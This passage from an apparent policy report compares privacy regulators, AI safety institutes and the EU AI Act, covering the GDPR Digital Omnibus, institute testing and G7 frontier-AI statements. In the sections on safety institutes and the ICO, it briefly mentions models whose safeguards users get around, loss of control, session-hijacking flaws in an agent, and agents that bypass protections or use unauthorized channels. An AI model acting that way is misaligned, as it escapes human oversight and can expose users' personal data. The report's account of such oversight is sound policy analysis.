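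The roundtable meets once a year and has no emergency powers, so it acts more slowly than its individual members. This is a weakness of the forum, not of privacy law. Where their national laws allow it, members could exchange information about ongoing cases much faster, without waiting for a joint statement.

### Cost: strict rules and conflicting ones

Industry groups make two complaints about cost that call for different solutions. One is that privacy rules are too strict, so companies lose useful data or delay products. The other is that regulators interpret similar rules differently, so a company selling one model in many countries has to satisfy several versions of the same principle.

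Tech7 (2024), a statement from the technology industry of the G7 countries, put the second complaint to the roundtable in Rome. It supports data protection but says that complex and sometimes conflicting interpretations of the rules make growth harder, especially for startups and smaller companies, and it asks regulators for "flexible, risk-based and globally harmonised interpretations". It does not estimate the cost of these conflicts, so it is better evidence of what the industry wants than of how much development the rules have prevented.

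A 2026 article in *International Data Privacy Law* by Wenlong Li and three colleagues provides independent evidence of the conflicts. They compared 19 regulatory guidelines from 2020 to 2024, along with enforcement actions against AI companies. According to PPC Land's *GDPR's AI training legal battle*, they found that regulators are converging on paper but diverging in practice. For example, the EDPB's draft exception for sensitive data relies on a search-engine ruling, but the ICO warned developers in 2024 not to assume that they could rely on such rulings.

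Full harmonization may be unrealistic even from industry's perspective. CIPL (2025), a paper based on discussions with data protection officers at leading companies, accepts that the use of legitimate interest can vary significantly with the technology and the stage of development. A single rule for every model would be simpler but could be wrong for many of them.

The regulators base their answer mainly on their independence and experience, two themes of their 2024 statement. An independent regulator can protect people whose interests conflict with a government's plans for growth, and an experienced one does not have to learn the subject while companies wait. Berjon argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that good regulation also helps an economy compete, because businesses invest where rules are clear and enforcement is predictable. Tech7 also wants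 predictability, so the disagreement is over how strict the rules should be, which experience in enforcing privacy law cannot settle.

It is therefore up to legislators to decide how strict privacy law should be. The roundtable can partly address the differences between its members, at least by publishing a comparison of how they treat scraping, legitimate interest and deletion, but it could not remove differences that come from the laws themselves.

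### The EU's proposed changes for AI training

EU legislators are now considering whether to loosen the GDPR for AI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Its proposed Article 88c would have expressly allowed companies to rely on legitimate interest when they develop or operate AI.

The EU member states initially opposed the article in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By May 21, a new draft again suggested that AI could rely on legitimate interest, Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says*. On October 21, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed on a negotiating position that includes a version of the article, now numbered 88bis.

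Under the main provisions described in *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), companies could use personal data for AI without consent on the basis of legitimate interest, but would still have to weigh their interest against those of the people concerned. Safeguards and the right to object would apply whatever the legal basis. Sensitive data could appear in training data only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

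The Council left the definition of personal data unchanged. The Commission had wanted to narrow it, but member states had opposed the change since February, and the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor also objected, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. But the Council added a rule on pseudonymized data, from which a company has removed direct identifiers such as names. Such data would not count as personal for a recipient that could not identify the people it describes.

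The privacy group noyb thinks the Council has conceded far too much. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the text would in effect presume that a company's interest in AI outweighs people's rights, even for posts and chats from decades ago, and that the safeguards mostly repeat existing duties. The second point is strong because the GDPR already includes the right to object. The first goes further than Cornelißen's reading, in which companies must still weigh that interest against people's rights. If the text becomes law, courts may have to decide how much that weighing requires.

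Business groups have been unhappy for the opposite reason. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main business confederation, complained that an earlier Council draft was a step in entirely the wrong direction because it retreated from simplification.

None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that.

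The change would clarify the legal basis for training in the EU, but it would not make deletion from a trained model easier. It could also widen the differences among the roundtable's members. Three of the four Canadian regulators found that OpenAI had no valid consent for training on public web data, while the Council's text would let a developer in France, Germany or Italy train without consent if its legitimate interest prevailed.

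## How the roundtable compares with AI safety institutes and the EU AI Act

Privacy law does not need to cover every AI risk if other bodies cover the rest. Since late 2023, several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and put the European Commission's AI Office in charge of enforcing its rules on general-purpose models. The table compares the powers of the institutes and the AI Office with those of the roundtable and its members.

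| | Roundtable | Member DPAs | AI safety institutes | EU AI Act, as enforced by the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Agreement among members | Privacy law; for the FTC, mainly consumer law | Government decisions and agreements with developers | An EU regulation that binds developers |
| Risks covered | Privacy | Misuse of personal data | Mainly cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control | Large-scale risks to safety, security and fundamental rights |
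| Access to models | None | Through investigations, within national law | By agreement, sometimes before release | On demand, including source code |
| Technical capacity | Borrowed from members | Usually small teams; Canada's federal office has a laboratory | Specialist testers, most numerous in the UK | Own staff and outside experts |
| Power to stop a product | None | Varies: Italy suspended ChatGPT, while Canada's federal office can only recommend | None | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

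A DPA such as the Garante can force a company to stop using personal data, but it may know little about the company's model until an investigation is well under way. Safety institutes may test a model before its public release, but they have to rely on the developer to act on the results. The AI Office formally has the power both to test models and to compel developers to act, but only since August 2, 2026.

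European DPAs can in principle impose larger fines under the GDPR than the Commission can for breaches of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The GDPR's maximum is 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 20 million euros, whichever is higher, compared with 3 percent or 15 million euros under those rules. However, DPAs have no authority over risks that involve no personal data.

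### What the safety institutes test

The UK's AI Security Institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Its staff measure how much a model could help someone attack computer systems or make chemical and biological weapons. They also test how well models work without supervision and how easily a determined user can get around the models' safeguards.

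The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST. The Commerce Department renamed the center in June 2025 and told it to concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The center also evaluates foreign models, including DeepSeek's. Japan's institute, which opened in February 2024, has focused more on guidance and testing tools, and its evaluation guide covers ten topics, including privacy protection. Canada's institute, founded in November 2024, is mainly a research program.

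When the four governments set up their institutes, none gave its institute the power to compel developers. Developers cooperate because they get expert testing, sometimes by people with access to secret information about threats, and because refusing would look bad. Voluntary cooperation can work quickly. In September 2025, OpenAI said the American center had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that operates a computer. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

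That fix probably did more for users' privacy than many changes to privacy notices, and no DPA had to order it. But OpenAI had chosen to give the testers access. A developer can legally refuse an institute access, and an institute that finds a serious problem cannot itself delay the release.

The institutes' international forum is the closest equivalent to the roundtable. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten founding members included the EU and every G7 country except Germany and Italy. Neither body can bind anyone, but the network's members, unlike the roundtable's, do technical work together, running the same tests on the same models and comparing their methods and results. In July 2025 they published an exercise on AI agents that covered leaks of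 sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks, and the roundtable has published nothing comparable on agents.

Members also work in pairs. On October 13, 2026, the UK and Canada renewed an agreement between their institutes while Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was visiting London, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes plans to share more information about frontier risks and possibly to exchange staff and coordinate evaluations. The agreement resembles the bilateral agreements among DPAs, except that the institutes may test models together.

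### The AI Act's rules for models

The AI Act covers developers inside or outside the EU if they place general-purpose models on the EU market, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. It therefore applies to American developers that do so without a European office.

Article 53 sets the basic duties. A developer must document how it trained and tested the model and give businesses that build on the model the information they need. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. The Commission's template for the summary asks for the main web domains from which the developer collected data, which could help a DPA find out whose information the model was trained on. The summary does not let individuals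 find out whether the training data includes their own.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". These are models whose capabilities are so advanced that they could cause serious harm across the EU, including harm to public safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate others. The developer must:

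- evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office;
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on from theft and tampering.

The Act's code of practice, published in July 2025, names four systemic risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Act therefore covers severe risks that privacy law misses because they do not involve personal data. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties also bind companies that did not sign.

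If a developer's documents are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code. It can ask the developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn from the EU market. It can also make a developer's promises legally binding. The commitments the ICO obtained from ten developers lack this legal backing, although the ICO can still enforce the underlying privacy law.

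### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which is separate from the pending proposal to loosen the GDPR, amended the Act with effect from July 27, 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, notes that they rolled back nothing already in force. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but developers of models on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

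The main delay concerns "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used in hiring, policing and border control. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers blamed the delay on late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

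Other changes to the Act directly affect privacy. Since December 2, 2026, it has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general-purpose image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and its developer has not taken reasonable precautions. Another amendment lets more developers use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This eases one of the problems that DPAs have with AI training, but it does not let developers train on scraped sensitive data for other purposes.

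The amendments also extended the AI Office's authority from models to many of the products built on them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the office sole power to enforce the Act against a system when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its underlying model. The office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to provide access to the system. National authorities can ask the office to take up a case, and it must tell them within four months whether it will.

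### Where DPAs have a role, and where they do not

Most of the roles that the AI Act gives DPAs concern high-risk systems. Article 74 requires each member state to name authorities that enforce the rules on these systems. For high-risk systems used in policing, migration, the courts and elections, including biometric systems, the state must choose either its DPA or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces the Act against the EU's own institutions.

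Article 77 gives a weaker role to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, which can include DPAs. When their work requires it, they can obtain the documents that the Act makes companies keep about certain high-risk systems. If the documents do not show whether a company has broken the law, they can ask the enforcement authority to organize a test. The 2026 amendments also route document requests through that authority and require it to answer without undue delay. DPAs must also take part in regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out new systems under supervision, if those systems process personal data.

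Neither article gives a DPA authority over general-purpose models. Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules for those models, so its AI Office supervises both OpenAI's models and ChatGPT under the Act. The Garante can still investigate ChatGPT under the GDPR, which the Act leaves intact apart from limited exceptions. But it cannot use the AI Act to demand the results of a test of whether a model could help someone build weapons, or to stop a model that fails one.

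The AI Office's exclusive power may even reduce the supervisory role that Article 74 reserves for DPAs. The exceptions to that power cover systems that police and border authorities provide themselves, so a developer that built a policing tool on its own model would apparently answer to the AI Office, while the police force using it would remain under national supervision.

In October 2024, the roundtable asked for DPAs to have a place in AI governance. EU lawmakers had already partly granted this. The AI Act, including both articles, had entered into force on August 1, and the EDPB had asked governments in July to choose DPAs as enforcement authorities for high-risk systems. The Act would almost certainly have given DPAs the same roles if the roundtable had never met.

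The statement could still have influenced the choices that the Act left to national governments, but it does not appear to have done so in Italy, which hosted the Rome meeting. Italy's AI law of September 2025 named the national cybersecurity agency and the government's digital agency as the main AI authorities, and left the Garante with the powers it already had. The roundtable's argument was already available to Italian lawmakers when they made that choice.

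The 2026 amendments add little evidence of the roundtable's influence. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor gave a joint opinion on the amendments in January, but the Commission had consulted the two bodies under a 2018 EU regulation. Under the final text, the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", subject to the EU's budget process. DPAs have been asking governments for much the same since 2021. The Act has a similar requirement for the national authorities that enforce it, so a DPA can benefit if its government makes it one of them.

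### The ICO and the AI Security Institute

In the UK, which is outside the AI Act, the ICO's role in AI governance depends on privacy law and on what ministers ask of it. In January 2026 the technology and business secretaries asked it for a plan to enable safe innovation with AI. The ICO (2026) replied in May with plans including a code of practice and guidance on AI agents. The request gave the regulator a role in encouraging businesses to adopt AI as much as in restraining them.

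A more direct link with AI safety came that autumn, when the ICO questioned developers about their agents and also contacted the AI Security Institute, as Stan reports. The institute could help the ICO understand how agents come to bypass protections or use unauthorized channels. It also runs its own tests, so the ICO may want to know what personal data an agent could reach if one went wrong.

The two bodies have good reason to work together. The ICO is concerned that people can extract training data from models, and Poireault notes that this data may include passwords and API keys, the codes programs use to access online services. An attacker could use them to break into other systems. A privacy problem could therefore lead to a security problem, and testing for only one could miss the connection.

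The contact is no stronger evidence of the roundtable's influence than the ICO's work with the ten developers, because in both cases the ICO had its own reasons and powers to act.

### The G7 takes up frontier AI without the privacy regulators

G7 governments also discussed frontier AI in 2026, through their digital ministers. The declaration the ministers adopted in Paris on May 29 (G7, 2026) covers much more than AI. The UK government's *G7 nations agree first ever joint approach to protecting children online* (2026) summarizes it as calling for AI systems that are secure against misuse, and for data to cross borders with strong privacy protection. Privacy thus came up mainly in connection with data flows, the subject that had led to the roundtable.

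The ministers went further at an online meeting on October 20. France, as chair, then issued a statement on the security of frontier AI. 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, summarizes the statement from a provisional translation by Japan's communications ministry. The statement lists cybersecurity problems, unintended behavior that could lead to a loss of control, and misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The ministers discussed what developers could do about these risks at every stage, including before release. The statement also calls for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents.

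For this work, the statement suggests drawing on the safety institutes' network, international standards bodies, the OECD and the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative under which developers voluntarily report on their safety practices. The roundtable is not on this list. The statement also raises the option of a high-level group to connect the G7's existing channels. The roundtable is not among the four channels it names, which are working groups on digital policy and on cybersecurity, a group of cyber experts from financial authorities, and a diplomatic group on cyber issues.

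This is fairly strong evidence that the roundtable has little part in the G7's work on frontier AI. Leaving privacy regulators out of talks about weapons is reasonable, since they have no special knowledge of the subject. Leaving them out of talks about incidents involving agents is harder to justify, because these incidents may expose personal data and the ICO was already investigating them when the ministers met. Where the law allows it, DPAs could at least share with the other groups what companies have told them about data breaches.

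Canada has proposed a more ambitious body, a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before their release. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that Solomon spoke to G7 counterparts about the board on September 22, but mentions no role for privacy regulators. The week before, Prime Minister Mark Carney had suggested basing it on the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators and makes recommendations that are not legally binding. A similar board could test AI models, but keeping one off the market would require governments to give the board that power or use their own.
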